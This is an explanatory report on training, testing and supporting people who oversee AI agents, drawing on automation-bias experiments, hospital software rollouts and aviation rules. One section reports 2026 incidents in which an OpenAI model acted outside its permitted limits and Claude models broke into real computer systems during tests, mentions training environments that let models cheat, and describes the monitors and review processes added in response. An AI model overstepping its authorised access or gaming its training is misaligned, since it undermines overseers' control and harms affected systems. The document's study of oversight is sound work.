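People who are new to overseeing an AI may try to check more than they have time for. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests, a task they had previously done themselves. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

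Faas and colleagues used workshops to study what people need from a screen. The workshops suggest that an overseer in her first days with a new procedure could spend too long on safe proposals and rush the rest, because she does not yet know which ones need attention. The study did not track errors over time.

People tend to check AI systems less as they gain experience with them. By default, Claude Code, an agent from the AI developer Anthropic that writes and runs software, asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of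 5%.

These users seem to be changing their own oversight procedure, moving gradually and without a go-live date from approving actions in advance to monitoring them live. The figures do not show which of the agent's actions were harmful, so it is unknown whether the change causes users to miss more harmful actions.

The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that experienced users stay alert. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with automatic approval she has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise even if she objected to the same actions as before. The Decoder also suggests that experienced users set more ambitious tasks, which could give them more to object to.

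Automatic approval may have risen for reasons other than carelessness. Anthropic's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that some users may be changing a default setting they never wanted. People who complete 750 sessions are probably also those who trusted the agent from the beginning, while the sceptics stopped using it. Separating growing trust from this selection effect would require comparing the same people's early and late sessions.

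A more worrying explanation is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated event. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced developers who take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions are usually true, so the shortcuts save time, but developers can miss errors when an assumption is false.

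Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of a reliable machine get little practice at the work they must take over when it fails. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about general uses of AI, such as writing essays, and some of it is self-reported. It supports their concern about overseers but does not show how fast an overseer's miss rate would rise.

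Habituation to warnings is not inevitable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on clinics where an AI checked the clinicians, rather than the reverse, and showed a red warning if it found a serious problem. After the clinic operator, Penda, made the tool more reliable and then began actively promoting its use, 20% of visits in the group with AI ended with a red warning unresolved, compared with 40% in the group without it. Clinicians in hospitals with thousands of unhelpful drug alerts accepted far fewer of them, so the quality of warnings probably matters more than their repetition.

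Unfamiliarity and habituation can both raise an overseer's miss rate, but unfamiliarity fades while habituation grows. In an invented example, an overseer's miss rate would be 10% if she were fully practised and alert. Unfamiliarity adds ten percentage points when the new procedure starts, and this effect halves every two weeks. Habituation adds half a percentage point each week.

| Weeks after go-live | Added by unfamiliarity | Added by habituation | Miss rate |
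|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 0 points | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 4 | 14.6% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 6 | 16.2% |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 20% |

A manager who measures the miss rate in weeks 4 and 8 will conclude that it has settled, although it is about to rise. One who measures it at go-live and in week 20 will conclude that the overseer has learned nothing, and may send her for training on buttons she already knows how to use. In reality, habituation would presumably level off at some point, and nobody has measured either the learning curve or the habituation curve for overseers.

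The miss rate alone can't show whether misses come from unfamiliarity or habituation, but records of decision times and blocks might. An unfamiliar overseer is likely to be slow and to make needless blocks as well as misses, while a habituated one is likely to be fast and block very little. If decisions are getting faster while misses and approvals both rise, more practice with the screen is unlikely to help.

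Experience with one kind of case may also affect how closely people check another. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that someone who has seen an AI do well at one task may expect it to do well at a quite different one. An overseer who moves from refunds to account closures could therefore trust the AI too much while still new to the task.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

In 2026, two leading AI developers changed how people oversee their agents after the agents took unauthorised actions. The developers' reports describe the new arrangements in some detail but include little information about the people doing the overseeing.

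OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it acted outside its permitted limits during limited use inside the company. Many existing controls dealt with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI added an automated monitor that follows the whole course of the agent's work and can pause it. When the monitor pauses the agent, it alerts the user, who examines what has happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

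This makes the user's decision harder. Instead of deciding whether the agent can take one particular step, she may now have to judge whether hours of work, in which each step looked acceptable, are leading to a result she would not approve of. OpenAI made these long sessions easier to inspect, which should help. But the user overseeing the agent is also the person who wants the work finished, and Mitchell and colleagues consider this double role one of the main difficulties in overseeing agents.

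OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The test covered only the software, and OpenAI has not published how often users wrongly let the agent continue or stopped it unnecessarily.

The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later tuned it to interrupt people less. This order is sensible for safety, but it could teach users to click "continue" out of habit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cautious monitor pauses 100 sessions in its first month, five of them harmful. Users learn that "continue" is the right answer 95% of the time. After tuning, the monitor pauses only 20 sessions, including the same five harmful ones. One pause in four is now justified,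 but users who keep the habit will miss the harmful sessions. This would be negative transfer even though the screen has not changed. OpenAI could reduce the risk by telling users how often recent pauses have been justified.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, in environments that a partner had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added software that blocks a dangerous action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its outside testers to monitor their tests continuously, using a monitor that alerts a person and ends any test that exceeds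 its permitted scope.

The same report describes human review of the artificial environments Anthropic uses for part of its model training. These are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a model can learn to cheat if one is faulty. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and people decide whether each flag is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process from scratch and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

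Some flawed environments still stayed in training longer than they should have because reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic had recently replaced the reviewers' procedure, so this case is about as close as public evidence comes to addressing errors after a change. But Anthropic does not say how many flags the reviewers dismissed or how many of those dismissals were wrong. It also does not say whether the mistakes happened before the new process, after it or both, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made reviewers more or less accurate.

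Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. With a stricter threshold, reviewers should miss fewer flawed environments but will probably also hold back more sound ones. Anthropic also hopes to make the flags more precise by working with the people who build the environments, which could help reviewers tell flawed environments from sound ones.

Even a published error rate for human reviewers would cover only the cases that software passes to them. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of further break-ins. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude, not a person, reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed more than 70 years. Anthropic also tested how well several automated monitors would have caught the known incidents, but the assessment includes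 no comparable test of human reviewers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently and will be able to interview Anthropic's staff.

The incidents also took a long time to detect. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest break-in then known, from April 2026. In August, Anthropic discovered an earlier one, from January. If the company had judged its oversight in June by counting recorded incidents, it would have missed all of these.

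## Training before and during the change

At the Australian children's hospital, potentially harmful errors rose after the software went live, even though staff had recently completed mandatory training. Many staff found the software hard to use. Westbrook and colleagues think these difficulties probably reflect the difference between a training session and a ward, where doctors have little time, face interruptions from colleagues and must fit prescribing around other work. They consider these pressures very hard to reproduce in training.

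The trial did not test this explanation, because everyone who used the software had been trained. Without training, errors might have risen even more. The explanation gets some support from 122 short interviews that Westbrook and colleagues held with doctors and nurses one, three, six and 26 weeks after go-live. By the last round, staff no longer mentioned many of the early problems, such as inexperience, so they had apparently learned on the ward what the training had not taught them. But they had begun to worry about new types of error, such as picking the wrong item from a drop-down menu. Training before go-live can do little about errors that nobody has seen yet, which is one reason to hold some training afterwards.

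### What the overseer has to learn

Suppose the mail-order firm now requires its overseer to check the customer's history for refunds above €50 instead of €200. She can learn the new rule in a minute, and a short quiz will confirm that she knows it. But she also has to stop approving €80 refunds at a glance, as she has done thousands of times. The quiz cannot show whether she has broken this habit, because the question reminds her of the rule. She also has to regain her old speed without skipping the new check when the queue grows. A one-hour briefing may teach her the rule without changing the habit or restoring her speed.

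People can keep their old routines even after their job changes. In their workshops on AI grading, Faas and colleagues found that most participants began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. Refund clerks who become overseers of an AI might likewise work out each refund from scratch. They would be careful but too slow, and nothing in the rules would make it clear that they were doing the wrong job.

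### Warnings compared with experience of failure

Many firms will tell their overseers that the AI makes mistakes and ask them to check its work. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people need to see such mistakes for themselves. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks, so checking took time from other work.

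On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid on ten faults, after being warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults. The experimenter had these students record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they could not overlook the aid's failures.

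A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, but failed to report the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
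| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The figures for the first unreported fault are consistent with eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Still, a warning alone left most students unprepared for the first failure.

The difference disappeared at the second unreported fault, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first. The mail-order overseer may not learn this way, because she seldom hears about her misses. Seeing failures in training could therefore help her for longer than it helped the students, although nobody has tested this.

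Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students against its wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to lose trust only in the function that failed.

If the mail-order firm's software puts red flags on risky refunds, practice should include harmful refunds that have no flag and harmful refunds for which the agent gives a convincing but wrong explanation. An overseer who has practised only on missing flags may still believe the explanations.

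### Passing a test first

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* used an updated version of the spacecraft simulation with 88 students. The students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours, then took a 45-minute test the next day and had to reach a set standard to continue. On the third day, they started using the aid, with the usual warning to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

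Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, nine (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The fourfold ratio is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in total, but it is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that seeing a particular kind of failure makes people check for it.

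The 20% is far below the 74% in the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that the test removed students who could not diagnose faults reliably. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the length of the practice and how students carried out repairs. Every student in the second experiment had to pass the test, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the pass mark.

It does show a limit of such tests. A fifth of the students who had proved they could find faults by hand, but had not yet seen the aid fail, accepted a wrong answer from it. The test measured whether they could find faults themselves, but catching the aid's mistake took a different skill, noticing that an answer they were given was wrong. A test of whether the mail-order firm's overseers know the refund rules could have the same limit.

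Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at how long the effect lasted. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference did not shrink over the session. Those who had seen the failure partly regained their trust in the aid but kept checking thoroughly. A transition period lasts weeks, and it is unknown whether overseers would still check more closely after a month.

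Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. A log that records whether the overseer opened the customer's history would show such a check as complete. In practice sessions, a trainer could instead ask the overseer which detail in the history decided the case.

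The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, even among experts. This need not contradict the spacecraft experiments, because practice with a reliable aid gives people no reason to distrust it. In the experiments, practice with failures reduced errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

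### Courses on the weaknesses of AI

More recent research has moved from spacecraft simulations to doctors who consult a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

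The doctors who could see flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If that difference came entirely from the three cases with flawed suggestions, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so its errors probably had an even larger effect on those who did.

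All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced the damage. But the doctors were still quite vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which is more than most firms would give an overseer after a change of screen.

Experience in the work also gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the lay people about 76%. People who answered the same questions without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors.

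*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

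If a firm introduces its new agent with a demonstration in which everything works, its overseers start much as these radiologists did. How much the ten correct suggestions contributed cannot be determined from the experiment, because every radiologist saw them. But given the results with the spacecraft aid, it would be sensible to include a few of the agent's mistakes in the first demonstration.

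### Feedback on right and wrong answers

People need to find out which of their answers were wrong, because they often cannot tell on their own. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. They apparently noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

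*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people repeatedly discussed questions with an AI adviser. They learned to rely less on a bad adviser only if they were shown the correct answers. Otherwise, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An overseer who practises on 200 cases without seeing the correct answers may therefore learn how to use the interface but very little about when to distrust the agent.

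Everyday oversight rarely gives people feedback on their mistaken approvals. Only 20% of the software developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their coding agents' actions. The rest had no regular way to find out that they had approved something harmful.

A review session after practice could help even if it contains no new information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people, who accepted plausible work from an AI agent without checking it properly and recognised this only when they looked back. In the main study, with 36 people, some participants found evidence of a hidden defect in the agent's code but misinterpreted it. A trainer who goes through such cases with an overseer can find out whether the overseer failed to look for the evidence or misinterpreted it. The overseer would need practice in where to look in the first case, and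 an explanation of what the evidence means in the second.

### Practice that teaches the wrong response

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into the turbulent air behind another aircraft shortly after take-off from New York. The pilot moved the rudder so hard from side to side that the forces broke part of the tail, and the plane crashed. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) uses the accident to show how training can cause errors. US investigators found that the airline's simulator had simulated such turbulence unrealistically and had inhibited the flight controls. A pilot could have learned a response that worked in the simulator but was dangerous in the air. The investigators considered this training a possible contributing factor, alongside the sensitive design of the rudder system.

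Pennings and colleagues then interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation. The experts worried most about time pressure that leads to rushed training, instructors who do not understand the limits of a simulator, and the difficulty of recreating dangerous situations realistically for trainees. The researchers chose the ten from their own professional network and asked them for examples of negative transfer, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

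A practice version of the overseer's screen can also teach her bad habits. Suppose it shows a pop-up whenever she approves a harmful proposal, and lets her take the approval back. This feedback is useful on the first day. If it stays on until go-live, she may get used to approving quickly and waiting for the pop-up, which the real software cannot show because it cannot identify harmful proposals. The firm should switch the pop-up off for the later practice sessions and give her the results at the end.

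If every harmful proposal in training involves a recent password reset, an overseer may learn to look only for password resets. Pennings and colleagues cite an experiment by Landman and others in which both too little and too much variety in practice could lead to negative transfer. The right amount of variety for overseers is hard to know in advance, but a single type of fraud is almost certainly too little.

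### A programme for the mail-order firm

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with rather artificial checking tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings. A training programme for overseers therefore has to combine a few tested elements with several that are only inferred.

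| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| Practice on cases where the AI is wrong | Tested on students in a simulator, within a single day |
| Showing the correct answers | Tested on people who took advice from an AI, but not on overseers |
| Paired cases for the old and new rules | Inferred from experiments on old habits |
| The real screen at the real pace | Inferred from hospital and aviation experience |
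| A pass mark for misses | Inferred, with calculable error rates |
| A refresher after two to four weeks | Inferred, and the timing is a judgement |

In a paired-case exercise, the overseer gets two refunds that look alike, one of €40 and one of €80. The old rule let her approve both at a glance, but the new one requires her to open the customer's history for the €80 refund, where she finds five other refunds in the past month. This makes her practise on a case where her old habit gives the wrong result. If unanswered proposals now take effect automatically, another pair can include a doubtful address change that she is tempted to leave for later. If she does, the practice screen shows her after an hour that the change has gone through.

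Training should mix these pairs with ordinary cases. If every practice refund falls between €50 and €200, she may learn to open every customer's history, even for a €10 refund, which would lengthen her queue for no benefit.

Training should use the real screen and run at the real pace of work. An overseer would need a full week of ordinary work to meet 20 harmful proposals, but she can review a designed set of 20 harmful and 80 harmless ones in 100 minutes, at one minute each. Some sessions should include interruptions and a visible queue, since Westbrook and colleagues attribute the gap between training and the ward to the absence of such pressures. Sessions should also be long, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. If this is correct, a 15-minute exercise would end before the problem appeared.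 Shadow mode, in which overseers use the new procedure on real cases while the old one still decides, would bring practice even closer to ordinary work.

**Pass mark based on missed cases.** Speed and confidence are poor signs that training has worked. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people given a new screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The firm should test overseers by counting the harmful proposals they let through. The result is more reliable when the test includes more harmful cases. The table compares an overseer whose true miss rate is 10% with one whose rate is 30%, assuming the cases are independent.

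| Harmful cases in the test | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing at a 10% miss rate | Chance of passing at a 30% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 15% |
| 20 | 3 | 87% | 11% |
| 40 | 7 | 96% | 6% |

With ten harmful cases, the firm would fail about a quarter of its good overseers and pass about one in seven of the poor ones. Twenty cases is a reasonable compromise for low-value refunds, but permanent account closures may justify 40.

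An overseer could avoid every miss by rejecting everything, so the test also needs a limit on needless blocks. At her usual rate of 5%, she would block four of 80 harmless proposals, and the firm might allow eight. Each retake should use new cases, and the firm should limit the number of retakes because someone with a 30% miss rate has an 11% chance of passing the 20-case test on one attempt but a 29% chance of passing at least once in three.

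An overseer will probably miss a larger share of harmful proposals at work than in the test, because in the test one proposal in five is harmful and she knows that someone is watching for her mistakes. The test can identify overseers who are not ready, but it cannot predict how many harmful actions will get through after go-live.

**The refresher.** People generally remember more from practice spread over several days than from the same amount in one sitting, and they lose skills they do not use. The overseer is most likely to lose her skill at catching harmful proposals, because she seldom sees one.

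A refresher two to four weeks after go-live should therefore consist mainly of harmful cases, with the answers shown afterwards. By then, the firm will also know about some real misses and faults in the screen and can build cases around them. Old habits can return after a break, so an overseer who comes back from a holiday during this time should get a few paired cases before opening the live queue.

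No experiment supports giving the refresher at two weeks rather than four, or at four rather than six. If the firm has enough overseers, it could randomly assign them to take the refresher in week two or week four, then give everyone the same test in week eight.

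## Support from supervisors and teams

An overseer who has passed her test will still get stuck in her first week. Perhaps a customer has two accounts, the new screen shows only one, and the agent proposes to close it. What happens next depends partly on the support around her. Firms use the word "support" for at least four different things:

- Help at the desk. Somebody who knows the new screen is nearby and can answer her question while the proposal waits.
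- Protected time. Her manager gives her fewer proposals or sets hours aside for questions, so that asking does not leave her with a longer queue.
- A second check. Another person looks at her decision before it takes effect.
- A climate in which people report errors. She can say that she approved a wrong closure yesterday without fearing for her job.

### Help at the desk and time to use it

The Australian children's hospital had support staff on its wards during the switch to new software. Potentially harmful errors still rose, though they might have risen further without the support staff. The interviews with the hospital's doctors and nurses are more useful for learning when people need help and with what.

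Westbrook and colleagues report that in the early weeks, staff blamed late medicines partly on inexperience and trouble accessing the software. Baysari, Hardie and colleagues (2018) report in *Longitudinal study of user experiences of a CPOE system* that staff first described workarounds at six months, when those early complaints had faded. These workarounds were unofficial ways of bypassing the software to keep routine work going.

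Workarounds could have started at any time after week six, because there were no interviews between then and week 26, but they need a different kind of help from first-week problems. In the first week, a helper can show the overseer where a button is. Six months later, the overseer may have discovered that typing "ok" in the box for reasons makes the buttons appear. She has no reason to ask about this, so a helper who waits for questions won't hear of it. Baysari and colleagues recommend support that adapts as people's difficulties change. A firm with ten days of a helper's time might therefore keep two of them for months three and six, when the helper would watch people work.

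Helpers can also collect problem reports for the people who maintain the software. *Capture and Classification of Problems During CPOE Deployment* (Kim, Miller and colleagues, 2007) analyses 278 reports from the three weeks after a children's hospital introduced prescribing software, about 13 a day. Some of the problems were specific to that hospital, so a supplier's standard training would probably not have covered them.

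People are unlikely to ask for help when their queue is too long. In *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition*, one staff member estimated that a five-minute task took 45 minutes when the new software arrived and still took 25 minutes later on. This is one person's rough estimate, but it shows two kinds of delay. Practice removed 20 of the 40 extra minutes, and temporary extra time would have covered those. The other 20 remained, and the staff member blamed the system for them. If a new oversight procedure is slower even after practice, a firm that plans only for a temporary slowdown will have a permanent backlog.

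### Sixteen hospitals learn a new operation

In the late 1990s, some heart surgeons began to operate through a small incision. Instead of clamping the aorta, the body's main artery, they blocked it from inside with a balloon. They could not see or feel the balloon, so they depended on colleagues to read the monitors and speak up. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001), in *Disrupted Routines*, studied 16 hospitals that adopted the technique. They conducted 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals on an index of success, using clinical data from all 669 operations that the hospitals performed in their first six months with the technique.

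To learn the technique, the surgeon chose and motivated a team, which rehearsed, tried the technique on patients, and reviewed the results together before trying again. In *Shortening the Team Learning Curve* (Cath Lab Digest, 2002), Edmondson said that teams whose members looked much the same on paper learned at different speeds. It helped if the surgeon told people why they had been picked, for instance because they were good at training others, and if the team did a careful dry run before its first patient.

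How surgeons presented the change also seemed to matter. Some treated the technique as equipment to plug in, and others treated it as a project for the whole team. In six of the seven most successful hospitals, team members remembered the surgeon saying that he needed to hear from them. Edmondson and colleagues also looked for psychological safety, a shared belief that nobody will be punished for speaking up in good faith.

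| | Seven most successful hospitals | Seven least successful hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety during early operations | 7 | 2 |
| Active coaching by the surgeon | 7 | 1 |

If psychological safety were unrelated to success, a split this uneven in its favour would occur about one time in 100, and for coaching about one time in 400. Chance is therefore less of a worry than other explanations. Edmondson and colleagues judged the climate from interviews, and success could have produced some of it, because people whose operations are going well may feel freer to speak and may remember their surgeon as a better coach. A surgeon who coaches well may also be better organised in other ways that nobody recorded.

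Sixteen hospitals are also too few to rule much out. Size, resources and support from senior management were not associated with success, but with 16 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant in the usual test. All the hospitals had excellent heart surgery departments, so the study cannot show how a poorly resourced one would have done. Edmondson and colleagues ran no statistical tests and called their ideas speculative. Edmondson treats findings from 16 sites as tests of whether an idea is plausible in a related paper, *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003).

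Keeping a team together may not be enough. Edmondson and colleagues expected stable membership to help but found no sign that it did. In the US crew study, however, accidents were more common among pilots who had just met.

The study's definition of success is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in errors. According to Cath Lab Digest, the researchers measured success by how much faster the operation became and how far each department made it part of ongoing practice. A mail-order firm would do well on both measures if its overseers all used the new screen within a week, and used it quickly, even if they missed twice as many stolen accounts as before.

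### A popular whiteboard that changed no measured outcome

A British experiment shows that the adoption of a procedure can be a poor guide to its effect on errors. Morgan, New and colleagues worked with two orthopaedic operating theatres (*Effectiveness of facilitated introduction of a standard operating procedure into routine processes*, 2015). A management consultant invited everyone from surgeons to porters to two two-hour sessions on how to standardise work and test changes. The staff then ranked their own ideas, and a surgeon, a trainee surgeon and two nurses developed the top-ranked one, a whiteboard that listed the plan, equipment and risks for each operation, with a written procedure for filling it in.

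The staff liked the whiteboard. They used it in all 29 operations researchers observed afterwards, other teams copied it, and it was still in use more than two years later. But compared with a control group that got no training, it did not significantly improve teamwork or use of the surgical safety checklist, or reduce complications, readmissions or length of stay.

The researchers also counted "glitches", departures from the normal process such as interruptions and omissions. These rose 64% in the theatres with the whiteboard, from 4.75 to 7.80 an hour, and doubled in the control group, from 4.92 to 9.79 an hour. The difference between the two increases could easily have been chance. Without a control group, the whiteboard would have looked harmful. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the general rise had to do with the sudden death of a key figure in the unit and a new computer system in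 the theatres, which arrived at about the same time, but it is not known how much of the rise came from the computers.

The experiment is only weak evidence that staff involvement is useless. It was small, some nurses and anaesthetists worked in both groups, and the observers started counting only when the patient entered the theatre. The whiteboard's main benefit may have been a quicker start to the day, which the observers would have missed. The researchers also doubted that the staff had picked the right problem, but kept their promise to let the staff choose. They later concluded that such projects need to balance staff control with expert guidance.

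A mail-order firm could give its overseers a say in how to introduce a new procedure but ask them to work on a specific error, such as approving cases without checking the customer's history. Overseers are rarely annoyed by the errors they miss, so if they can choose any problem to work on, they may reasonably choose one that annoys them more.

Morgan and colleagues' experiment was one of five linked studies in British hospitals. *Combining Systems and Teamwork Approaches to Enhance the Effectiveness of Safety Improvement* (2017) pools the five studies, which covered 453 operations. Teamwork training alone improved teamwork and use of the safety checklist, but not technical performance. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome* (2015), this training was a one-day course with weekly follow-up for six weeks. Combining teamwork training with a redesign of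 the work produced the best results. The comparison is indirect because the approaches were tried in different hospitals, but it suggests that a firm should fix a badly designed screen as well as encourage staff to complain about it.

The hospitals also struggled to free people for the sessions, because either staff had to stay late or managers had to cancel operations. Morgan and colleagues found that managers and senior surgeons rarely thought future safety was worth the lost work. Managers can easily promise protected time before go-live, but they will probably cut it first when the queue grows.

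### Good supervision can raise the error count

Suppose the mail-order firm has two teams. One supervisor criticises people for mistakes, and the other thanks them for reporting them.

| | Critical supervisor | Encouraging supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misses per week | 4 | 3 |
| Share that somebody reports | 25% | 67% |
| Recorded misses per week | 1 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but any firm that judges its supervisors by recorded errors faces this problem. The encouraging supervisor has the better team and twice the recorded misses. If she loses her bonus because of those misses, she will learn to discourage reports, and recorded misses will fall because fewer are reported.

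Edmondson met this difficulty while researching drug errors in hospitals, before she studied the surgical teams. She told Cath Lab Digest that a unit's social climate affected how comfortable people were about catching each other's mistakes. She thought much of the difference came from the nurse managers. A unit where nurses catch more mistakes has more to record, even if it doesn't make more mistakes.

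Support usually increases at go-live, which can lead people to report more errors. The firm should not use error counts from this period to compare supervisors, but it can still use the reports to find faults in the screen, and having more of them helps.

### How airlines supervise newly qualified pilots

An overseer who feels free to speak up may still say nothing because she doesn't know enough to spot the mistake. Airlines have rules for this problem. In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off in Denver. The first officer, who was at the controls, had little experience in that type of aircraft and had not flown for 24 days. The captain was experienced but also new to the type. In a 1989 accident in New York, the captain had only 138 hours as an airline captain, and the first officer was making his first unsupervised take-off in a Boeing 737 after 39 days without flying.

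The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, describes both accidents in *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995) and explains that ordinary scheduling made such pairings likely. Pilots bid for schedules, the most experienced got the best ones, and the newest often waited in reserve for days or weeks. The new pilots therefore got little practice just after qualifying and were more likely to fly with each other. Similarly, a firm that lets senior overseers choose their shifts first could end up with two new overseers working together on a Saturday night.

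The FAA's rule has several parts:

- A new first officer must do the job under the supervision of a check pilot. Watching from a spare seat no longer counts.
- Captains and first officers must fly at least 100 hours in airline service within 120 days of qualifying on a new type. The FAA (2013) confirms that supervised hours count towards the 100, and that initial training on some aircraft requires 25 of them.
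- At least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours on the type.
- If the first officer has fewer than 100 hours, the captain must make the take-offs and landings in difficult conditions, unless the captain is a check pilot. The text in LegalFix's *Pilot operating limitations and pairing requirements* lists poor visibility, a wet or snowy runway and strong crosswinds, among others.

The two sections that contain these rules were still in the regulations in May 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Crewmember Qualifications*.

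Nobody seems to have measured whether the rules prevented accidents. The FAA forecast that they would cost about $45 million over ten years and that the benefits would justify the cost. A comparison of accidents before and after 1995 would probably understate the effect, because most airlines already followed voluntary guidance the FAA had issued in 1988. The thresholds are also partly guesswork. Several supporters of the 75-hour limit conceded the number might be arbitrary, and the NTSB wanted at least 100 hours for both newly qualified captains and newly qualified first officers.

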